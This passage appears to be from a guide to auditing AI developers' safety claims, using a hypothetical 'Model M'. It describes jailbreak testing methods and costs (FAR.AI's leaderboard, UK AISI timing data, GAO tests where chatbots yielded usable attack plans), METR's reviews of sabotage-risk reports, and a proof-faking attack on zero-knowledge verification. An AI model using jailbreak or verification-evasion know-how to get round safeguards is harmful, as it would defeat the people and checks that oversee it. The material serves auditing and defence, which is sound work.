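While repairing the first fault, they introduced another. The new scorer looked for two particular words among the 50 most likely next words. It usually found neither and returned a default answer, so the measured effect of layout and wording edits dropped to exactly zero. They noticed the fault only because they inspected the scorer's output for each cell.

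The same kind of fault could easily produce Model M's result, although the study did not test jailbreaks. If the judge's software records "refused" whenever it cannot read a reply, it counts a harmful answer in an unexpected format as a refusal, and the system card reports zero. An auditor can check for this by running a few known harmful replies through the scoring program and seeing whether it counts them as harmful.

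Li and colleagues then put each cell through six checks. The edits had to reach the scorer, the model had to beat guessing, the denominator had to be large enough, and the error margins had to account for the pairing. They also had to state each benchmark's type and test every repair. No cell reached the confirmatory grade. Three were ineligible, three relied on an unvalidated scorer, two failed the numerical checks and two were "exploratory".

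No cell could have become confirmatory, whatever the data showed, because Li and colleagues had proposed the last two checks but not fully implemented them. The two exploratory cells passed every check then in force, with ratios of about 13 and 8. The absence of confirmatory cells is therefore not evidence against the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten cells changed verdict after the repairs, which is better evidence that the faults mattered. All of these results come from one team's software and two small models, so how common such faults are elsewhere is unknown.

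They ask auditors to publish a history of errors with every audit meant for governance. Each entry should record an identifier, when and how someone found the error, which results it affected, the wrong number as first reported, whether an earlier repair caused it, the fix, how much the result changed and what remains unfixed. They consider an entry unauditable if it lacks the wrong number or the size of the change. Their own appendix condenses those two fields and leaves the details to a data release that did not accompany the paper, so it does not yet meet their rule. A developer that handed over such a log would still give an auditor far more than most system cards contain.

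### Complying with a standard and missing its purpose

A standard for audits might seem to solve these problems, and forensic science already has one. American crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample from a crime scene points to a suspect. Each laboratory must validate the software before using it in casework, and ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets requirements for that validation. One federal court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results.

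Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared the standard with five validation reports totaling more than 280 pages. They listed the standard's requirements, interpreted vague wording as permissively as possible, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy each requirement. All five reports complied under that interpretation, but they fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

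The lack of criteria is the closest parallel to Model M. The standard defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications" but does not require laboratories to write any down. The reports called results "high", "close" or "as expected" without saying what would have been too low or unexpected. In one report, the laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected even though the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%. None of the five reports described a failure as unacceptable or used its failures to rule out any type of DNA sample, although the validation was meant to set such limits.

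There were also gaps in what the laboratories tested. In casework, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, but in two of the reports the laboratories gave the software the true number. This matters because analysts can get the number wrong. In another report, which used real estimates, they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Reports also described the test samples as "varying" in the amount of DNA, often without giving the ranges, so a third party could not tell which conditions the tests had covered.

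Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of wrong estimates and perform "sufficient" studies. A laboratory can meet any of these requirements by writing one sentence. The standard also separates requirements that belong together, so a laboratory can measure accuracy in one experiment and vary the analyst's inputs in another without learning how the analyst's mistakes affect accuracy.

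The study is limited evidence. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only one claims to follow it. The study deliberately used a permissive reading of the standard, and an official assessor might be stricter. The five reports are also a small share of the 100 or so that probably exist. But the study does show that the standard's wording permits poor audits, which is a warning for AI. The suggested remedies are to name who must do each task, to set a minimum amount of work and to require the intermediate steps, such as writing down the intended range of use before choosing test samples. "The developer shall consider extreme inputs" would permit poor audits in the same way, so a better requirement would be "The developer shall state, before testing, the failure rate at which it will not release the model."

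### What the law requires

Auditors can ask for some records that the law requires, but these give less detail than they would like. The EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation that covers testing and the results of evaluation, and to provide it to the EU's AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing. Li and colleagues point out that the Act does not mandate any particular academic benchmark.

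The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) helps providers show that they meet both articles. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to keeping their documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the forensic standard would have benefited from a similar warning.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. If a developer redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An auditor can therefore assume that the redacted information still exists, but the law gives private auditors no right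 to see it. The law does not require developers to hire an auditor, but they must disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

New York's law has changed since many summaries of it appeared. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. The governor signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendment, which replaced the original article, on 27 March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, much of the new text comes from California's law, although several original provisions survive.

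The current version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. An auditor should use the new article's section 1421, on transparency, to find what developers must now disclose, and should not cite the 2025 wording on replication as a duty. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states require large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Publication helps an auditor because it gives each threshold a date that the developer cannot change unnoticed.

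Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model has a new owner or the information changes materially. This filing is separate from any test records.

### One traced record for Model M

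The table follows the result "0 harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts" through the chain. The middle column shows a complete record, and the right-hand column shows what Model M's developer hands over.

| Link | Complete record | Model M's record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Exact model version, public chat application, all safeguards on | "Model M" |
| Criterion | No more than 2 harmful answers in 3,000; set on 4 May by the head of safeguards, with a page of reasons; hash sent to the auditor that day | A slide from 15 May, the day after scoring ended, calls the result "within tolerance" |
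| Test design | 600 plain requests and 2,400 attacked versions in six categories; single prompts in English and Spanish | "A diverse set of challenging prompts" |
| Raw result | 3,040 calls from 11 to 13 May, each with its prompt, reply, time and identifier | Transcripts withheld; a spreadsheet of totals |
| Scoring | Judge's version and instructions; it missed 6 of 120 replies that two biologists had rated harmful | "An automated grader" |
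| Exclusions | 40 calls ended in a server error before any reply; the team repeated all 40 | None listed, but the server's access log shows 3,212 calls |
| Conclusion | 0 of 3,000 flagged, with the calculation and a note of the judge's 5% miss rate | "0 harmful answers" |
| Decision | Named executive approved release on 20 May; the biosecurity lead's written objection attached | "Safety review complete" |

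The complete record would show an auditor at once that the test included no long conversations and only two languages, so the test could support only part of the restated claim. The record would also show that the judge misses about one harmful reply in 20 and that one senior member of staff disagreed with the release, but it does not make Model M safe.

The developer's access log contains 212 more calls than the published total, nearly 7% of all calls made. The system card alone could not have revealed this discrepancy. The extra calls may be server errors, rehearsals or repeated runs, or they may include the harmful answers. The slide suggests that nobody set a threshold before the test, but a missing document is weak evidence that it never existed. The auditor asks the developer in writing for the 212 calls, the judge's instructions and any earlier document that mentions a threshold, and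 sets a date for the reply.

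## What to do when the original analysis is unavailable

If Model M's developer says a record is unavailable, the auditor first has to find out why. The developer may be withholding the record, or may have redacted it, lost it or never made it, and could find it convenient to call the record confidential in any of these cases.

| What happened | Questions that reveal it | What it means for the audit |
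|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Who keeps the file, how large is it, and when did anyone last change it? Would the developer show it on its own premises? | The evidence exists, so the auditor should negotiate for access before settling for less |
| Redacted | What kind of information does each redaction cover? Would any of it change the conclusion? | The visible part is usable, but someone independent should read the whole |
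| Lost | When did the record last exist, and what deleted it? Do backups, cloud bills or other documents mention it? | Testers may be able to repeat the work, but nobody can check the original result |
| Never done | Who did the analysis, on what date, and which decision relied on it? | There is nothing to confirm, and the absence is a finding about the developer |

These questions are about small facts because those are hard to invent consistently. If two employees separately describe the same memo, with the same author and the same number in it, the memo probably exists. The developer can also send a hash of a withheld file. The hash shows only that the file exists now, but it lets a later inspector detect whether the file has been edited since.

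Losing the original analysis is more suspicious if it happened after the auditor asked for the analysis or if it broke the company's own rule on keeping records. If the developer never did the analysis, it may offer to do it now. The new analysis can be useful evidence about the model, but it played no part in the decision to release the model, and the auditor should record when it was done.

### Confirming the old test or running a new one

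The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two ways for outsiders to check a safety claim. In a confirmatory assessment, they examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow from the results. In a robustness assessment, they examine the model's safety using different methods from the developer's. Outsiders can also contribute expertise to the developer's internal tests, which the forum calls supplementation, but this adds to the developer's evidence without checking it.

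Confirmation takes three forms, and each needs different records. Replication means running the developer's tests again, which may require a near-identical version of the model and everything from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. A methodology review means reading the test designs to judge whether they measure the right thing, but assessors cannot catch errors that arose when the tests ran. A holistic review means following the reasoning from the results to the decision. The forum warns that the documents for a holistic review describe the intended design, which may differ from what the company operates.

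Robustness assessments are either open-ended, with the assessor choosing what to measure, or adversarial, with the assessor trying to break the safeguards. For both, the assessor must use the model directly but needs fewer of the developer's records. For adversarial testing, the forum suggests giving the assessor a version of the model with representative safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and a clear statement of what the model may and may not answer.

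Missing records therefore hinder confirmation of the developer's result much more than they hinder robustness testing. But robustness testing can't show whether that result was correct. If an outside team gets harmful answers from Model M in an afternoon, that is evidence against the claim that the model is safe, but the developer may still have correctly counted 0 harmful answers to its own 3,000 prompts. If the team fails, the developer's count could still be wrong.

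The forum's account describes what its member companies do or are considering, and leaves much of the timing and depth of outside assessment to them. An auditor should not treat it as a minimum standard.

### Six substitutes, from strongest to weakest

This section ranks substitutes by how much of the developer's own analysis each one restores. If the only question were whether Model M is safe, an independent test would rank much higher.

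Supervised reading on the developer's premises comes first because the auditor can see the transcripts, the list of dropped runs, the emails about the threshold and the minutes of the release decision together. It can support claims about what the developer tested, what it found and who approved the result. The main danger is that the developer chooses which files the auditor sees. Because time is short, the auditor usually reads a sample. If the judge had missed six harmful replies among the 3,000, an auditor who read 300 at random would have about a 47% chance of finding at least one. It is better to also read the replies that the judge scored just below its cut-off, where its mistakes are more likely.

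When the auditor can get the raw transcripts but not the original analysis, the next best option is to score the transcripts again with a different judge and have human experts settle the cases where the two judges disagree. Rescoring can support the published count if the set of transcripts is complete and unedited, which the auditor should check against the server's log. The result can mislead if both judges have the same blind spot, for example because they run on the same underlying model. Rescoring also can't fix a test whose prompts were too easy.

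Rerunning the developer's method produces new replies to the old prompts, which can show whether the published figure is roughly repeatable and expose errors in the original software. The forum notes that assessors more often repeat selected tests than the whole suite, choosing results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Small differences between runs mean little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. For example, a rerun of Model M's 3,000 prompts might give four harmful answers where the developer reported none. If the true failure rate was the same in both runs, each of the four failures was equally likely to occur in either run, so all four would occur in the rerun about one time in 16. That result would justify more questions but would not prove that the developer lied. A perfect score on the rerun could also mislead, because the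 developer may have trained the model on those prompts since the original test.

Written answers and interviews can support claims about intentions and decisions that a rerun could not reveal, such as why the team chose a threshold or whether anyone objected. But the auditor learns only what people remember, believe or are willing to say. Interviews are stronger evidence if the employee has not seen the company's written answers, and if the auditor asks for details that could be checked against logs.

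An independent test by another method ranks fifth because it restores none of the missing analysis. It can support or contradict the claim that the model is safe, within the limits of the attacks the auditor tried. It is misleading to present such a test as confirmation of the original analysis. For example, "Outside experts also found no universal jailbreak" sounds like a check on the developer's 200 hours of red teaming, but the outside experts may have worked for two days with other methods.

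As a last resort, an auditor can draw inferences from public documents by comparing the system card with the safety framework, release notes, incident reports and jailbreaks that users have posted. This can establish what the developer has claimed, and sometimes that two of its claims conflict, but not that an unpublished test took place or was any good. A developer that publishes polished documents may also look safer than one that publishes its failures.

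### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments by combining several of these substitutes, and has published unusually detailed accounts of its reviews. The first two assessments concern sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, and the third concerns automating research. None of them covers jailbreaks, so METR's findings about Claude are not evidence about claims like Model M's, though its review method can still be used to check them.

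For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its tests and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's autonomy. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

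One of the checklist answers turned out to be unreliable. Anthropic first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because people read that reasoning to monitor the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Written answers can be wrong even when nobody has lied, so collecting them without asking follow-up questions is only part of an auditor's job.

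METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR considered their scope, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden material affected any of METR's disagreements. Any auditor could reuse these four criteria. METR judged the redactions justified. The only ones material to its assessment covered estimates of the growth in computing power between models, which METR could not directly verify, and details of how two models differed. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning was overconfident.

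For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It gave each main claim separate ratings for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and METR's own agreement. METR labelled objections that private answers had removed "Issue resolved by private correspondence", so readers can see which of its conclusions they have to take on trust.

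Private evidence did not always help the company. Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about one of the four central claims and found significant weaknesses in the reasoning for two. Its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

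METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the most critical of the three. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and had reported that none believed it could. This time METR saw the survey questions. The lowest probability available was "<50%", so a unanimous result was compatible with almost any risk below 50%.

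The count was also wrong. Five employees had initially given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had then changed their answers to no. By May, it had learned that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had repeated an error that it could have caught by reading the individual responses, which is a good reason to rank raw records above summaries. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and months of public use, and called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

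Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. METR disclosed this and said it wants future agreements to cover redactions only. It also wrote two versions of each review, one on the report as first received and one on the report with Anthropic's corrections, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first. This is good practice because a review of only the corrected text would hide how many of the problems an outsider had to find. In October, for example, an earlier version of the review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a wider pilot with four companies, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

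### Secure access to hazardous records

Developers often justify withholding information by citing the risk of a leak. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce on this problem with support from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts. It uses three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for black-box, grey-box and white-box access. These are different from the AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much an audit takes on trust.

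Their Access–Risk Matrix rates each combination of access type and harm, such as theft of the model, as low, medium or high risk. Permission to alter the model's internals carries the most risk. Access to evaluation data and results, which Model M's auditor needs, is one of the two types with the lowest overall risk. An evaluator can have the results at AL2, without the full access to the model that AL3 brings. Hurel and colleagues point out that the files could still help someone write a jailbreak. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative and expect to revise as evidence accumulates.

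Their proposed controls suit a supervised reading well:

- a no-export environment, where the auditor can work with the files but cannot copy them out;
- security screening, and access to only what the task requires;
- logs of each session, which someone reviews;
- credentials that expire automatically when the work ends;
- a contract that covers the destruction of data and the reporting of leaks.

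With such controls available, a developer can reasonably refuse to email the transcripts because they are hazardous, but that is a poor reason to stop a screened specialist from reading them in a locked room. The session logs show which files the auditor found interesting, so ideally they should go to the developer's security staff and not to the team whose tests are under review.

### Proving a result without showing the records

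Another approach is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which also certifies the result. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure of this kind for developers and auditors who do not trust each other.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
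2. The enclave starts from published software, and the hardware signs a statement of exactly what it has loaded. This statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test. Neither can see what the other has sent.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a second attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. Both go into a public log.
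5. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, another attestation can show that the reply came from the model that received that result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. It ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit, and it answered 51.4% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for an uncompressed copy on a graphics chip. Toxic outputs were about equally common, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, roughly 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. They estimate that newer chips that support enclaves might cut this to about five times, but these chips could not yet combine several processors in one enclave, as the largest models require. Everyone involved also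 has to trust the hardware's maker.

Cryptography can reduce the need to take a developer's word for a result. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove the result of a calculation without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes that developers publish test results with such a proof and a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a user later receives a reply with a proof that matches the hash, they know the reply came from the tested model.

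These proofs have become faster. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) certifies properties that an auditor defines, and reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Those times cover only some of the models' operations, on text of 512 tokens, which is far shorter than a 200-turn conversation. A proof also covers only the weights that the developer committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can produce valid proofs while doing far less computation than its model's advertised size implies.

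Attestations and proofs can establish that this code ran on this model and gave this result, but not that the test was good. An enclave would have run the faulty scoring software that Li and colleagues found in their own benchmark audit, and signed the wrong score. The secrecy that makes the method attractive also makes such errors harder to catch, because an auditor who receives only an overall score cannot read the replies. The auditor should therefore check the scoring program with known harmful replies before the run. The attested software also has to include the classifiers that the public version uses. The developer should have to log every run, because otherwise it could repeat the test and publish only the best score.

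Neither method can verify a test that was run without it. If Model M's developer still has the weights and the prompts, it could rerun the 3,000 prompts under attestation, but this would verify only the new result. The original would remain unverified.

### What the auditor can say about Model M

The developer replies on the agreed date. It refuses to release the 3,000 prompts and transcripts because of the biological hazard, and it declines to allow a supervised reading. It sends the judge's instructions, with the sample replies blacked out, and a hash of the archive. It says the 212 extra calls were all server errors.

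The auditor goes back to the server's access log, which records the size of every reply. The server returned nothing in 140 of the 212 calls, which fits the developer's explanation, but it returned text in the other 72. After a second letter, the developer corrects its answer. It says that those 72 replies had been cut off at a length limit, so the team sent the prompts again, and the software overwrote the first replies. An engineer who has not seen either letter gives the same account in an interview. The head of safeguards, when asked, says that nobody set a threshold before the test.

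| Missing item | Diagnosis | Best substitute available | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and transcripts | Withheld | Written answers | The archive exists; its contents are unverified |
| Sample replies in the judge's instructions | Redacted | The visible text | The judge counts a reply as harmful only if it contains a complete procedure |
| First replies to 72 prompts | Lost | Access log and one interview | Between 0 and 72 of them were harmful, or up to 2.4% of the 3,000 prompts |
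| Threshold | Never done | Interview | The developer chose no threshold before testing |
| Records of the 200 hours of red teaming | Withheld | Written answer and two interviews | Five contractors each worked 40 hours, by their own account; what they found is unverified |

The statement about the threshold comes from an interview, but it is fairly reliable because it embarrasses the company that made it. The judge's instructions matter even more, because the restated claim counts correct guidance on half of the key steps as harmful help, while this judge would pass a reply that gave nine steps out of ten. The developer's reported zero, even if accurate, therefore doesn't show whether the restated claim is true.

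No substitute on offer can show whether the zero is accurate. The rule for such a claim is to report it as unverified, neither true nor false. If auditors treated unverified claims as true, developers would gain by hiding bad results. If they treated them as false, they would be accusing a developer that may have had a sound reason for secrecy. The auditor also has to say who withheld what, for what reason, and which access would settle the matter, so that "unverified" does not become a comfortable place to hide. For Model M, the entry might read:

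> The developer's claim of "0 harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts" is unverified. The developer withheld the prompts and replies, citing biological hazard, and declined to let the auditor read them under supervision. The first replies to 72 of the prompts no longer exist. The auditor found no evidence that the figure is false, but only the developer's own statements support it. A screened biologist could settle most of the question by rescoring the archived replies on the developer's premises.

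A regulator or customer may still refuse to rely on an unverified claim, and that would be reasonable for a dangerous biology task. The auditor can test the broader claim, that a novice cannot get material help from Model M, without the archive by using the public product.

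## Testing the system again with hostile and unusual inputs

An independent test of Model M can show whether a novice gets dangerous help from the product now on sale. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the configuration of the system.
2. Choose requests that stand for the harm.
3. Match the attackers' skill and budget to the threat actor.
4. Choose the judge and measure how often it is wrong.
5. Set the rule for stopping.
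6. Record every attempt, including the ones that fail.

The auditor should write down the first five choices before sending any prompts. Otherwise the auditor could keep changing them until the system gives a bad result, just as a developer could keep changing them to get a good one.

### The system and the requests

The restated claim about Model M covers the public chat application with every safeguard on, so the auditor should test that product through ordinary paid accounts. The developer may adjust a classifier during the test, which the auditor can detect by sending the same 20 borderline but harmless questions every morning. If Model M answers 15 of them on Monday and six on Thursday, something has probably changed, and the auditor should report the results from before and after the change separately.

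A test of the whole product doesn't show which layer stopped an attack. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI first sent each model 360 harmful requests, ten times each, with no jailbreak. Claude Fable 5's filters blocked every one before the model could reply, so this result doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked under 3% of the technical chemistry requests at that stage, but none of the requests in that category produced harmful help, so a later layer must have stopped the rest.

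An auditor can test one layer at a time only if the developer switches the others off. Government testers sometimes get this kind of access. According to the news site CyberScoop, Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its jailbreak classifier and to Claude at different stages of development, and another developer gave the British government models without any guardrails for testing. Model M's auditor hasn't been offered this access but can do without it, because the claim is about the whole product.

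The test requests need to be chosen as carefully as the configuration. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and found that many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it, yet a model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe.

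FAR.AI wrote two kinds of request to avoid this. Half of the 360 requests are technical questions that state no bad intent but have little use except to cause harm, and the other half are plainly malicious. Two outside experts rated each technical question on how feasible and harmful it was, and on whether someone could reword it innocently. They agreed less often on chemistry and explosives, where industry uses much of the same knowledge.

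A test should also include harmless requests, to catch a system that blocks too much. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark has more than 1,000 hostile prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart, and reports both harmful answers and needless refusals. Scale AI keeps some of the prompts private so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident.

### Matching the attack to the attacker

A static attack is a text that the tester fixes in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the system's replies. Static attacks take little effort to run, and testers can compare models by sending each one exactly the same attacks. But real attackers adapt, so a system that resists a fixed list may still fail against a patient person.

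Automated tools can try thousands of combinations overnight, while human testers are better at noticing a weak refusal and following it up. An auditor with enough money would use both, starting with the automated search so that the testers don't spend time rediscovering known weaknesses.

Auditors can also automate conversations. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's November 2026 paper recommends using one AI model to play the user and react to the tested model's answers, so each run can develop differently. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This rule is sensible because an attacker may need only one such reply, but it makes the model more likely to fail in longer conversations. The auditor therefore has to fix the number of turns and publish it with the failure rate.

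The budget should come from the threat actor in the claim. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an idea of the hours that specialists need to find a universal jailbreak:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, by subject | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
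| The latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Some of these systems would have passed a red-team test that stopped after two hours. The comparison by subject suggests that testers should not use easier topics to check a claim about biology, because developers concentrate their defences on a few kinds of misuse.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The team got the ten-minute result with a public attack it already knew, so the time partly reflects which attacks the team had available. A novice who found the same attack on a forum might have been nearly as quick. But professionals recorded these times, and turning them into an estimate of risk takes further steps.

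Davies also found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In data from a public competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained about a tenth of the differences in robustness. He attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment in safeguards, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable successor to Model M will be safer.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

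FAR.AI's test is a good example of low-effort, static attacks at scale. In June and July 2026 the group assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which software can combine into more than 100 million attacks. It tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together without tuning them to any particular model.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones from that domain, again requiring it to work on at least half. Attacks that passed both rounds were tried on all 72 requests in the domain, and FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least three quarters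 of them. The small first round eliminates few universal attacks, since an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing it.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
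| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The average cost is the money FAR.AI spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the two models where it found none, the figure is a statistical lower bound. The bound is the same for both, so it can't show which model is stronger.

FAR.AI also modelled how much an attacker would spend in each domain before confirming a first universal jailbreak. Excluding biology, the estimated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. The order of the models stays the same under these changes in assumptions, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

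FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards asks developers to resist these common attacks using defences that other developers already run. A system that fails the standard has a weakness its developer could have prevented, but passing shows only that the system resisted the attacks in the test. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which it considers especially effective against the best-defended systems, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Expertise also made a large difference, as about 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones.

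The $14,200 cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 applies to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit. A skilled person using another method might spend much less.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* slightly overstates the result in saying that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". When FAR.AI sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, its judge found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave harmful help with one of the cyber requests. That may have been a false alarm, but "no universal jailbreak found" is the more accurate claim. In the same test, Grok 4.5 gave harmful help with 15 of the 180 technical requests.

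### How much the judge missed

FAR.AI's judge was a language model that scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and flagged it as harmful only if all three scores passed. To measure the judge's errors, five of the group's red-teamers labelled 600 replies by hand, then rechecked every disagreement with the judge without knowing who had given which label. The judge had flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

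In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 harmful replies. If it missed a third of harmful replies to every attack, an attack that worked every time would score about 67%, below FAR.AI's 75% cut-off for counting it as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. On the two strongest models, finding no biology jailbreaks is still weaker evidence than finding no cyber jailbreaks, because the judge missed only 11% of harmful replies in cyber.

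FAR.AI argues that the judge's misses do not affect its comparison of models. It has good evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because the judge missed similar shares of their harmful replies (25% and 23%). It has no such figure for Claude or GPT, because the 200 replies it checked from older versions of those models included none that people finally judged harmful. That lack of harmful replies is itself reassuring, and the judge's errors are very unlikely to explain a gap of 448 universal jailbreaks to none. If the gap had been smaller, not knowing the judge's error rate for Claude and GPT would have been a serious problem.

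The labellers were not biologists, and FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Disproving Model M's restated claim requires showing that the model gave correct guidance on half of the key steps, so FAR.AI's method could show that the safeguards had failed but could not disprove the claim.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as a determined customer might, without telling the developers. Investigators chose two scenarios, an attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that they tested each model only once.

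According to the news site MeriTalk (2026), the safeguards on all four platforms intervened, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but GAO's investigators got past them and had usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. In its report, dated 16 October and released on 18 November, GAO withheld its prompts and did not name the platform behind each result.

The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They consulted experts and visited sites, then concluded that the plans were "largely viable". The plans also had mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which the event wasn't taking place.

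Several of the developers' objections concern the design of the tests. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring a gain in speed was outside its scope. The lack of this comparison is the most important gap for anyone who wants to use the result as evidence that the chatbots add danger.

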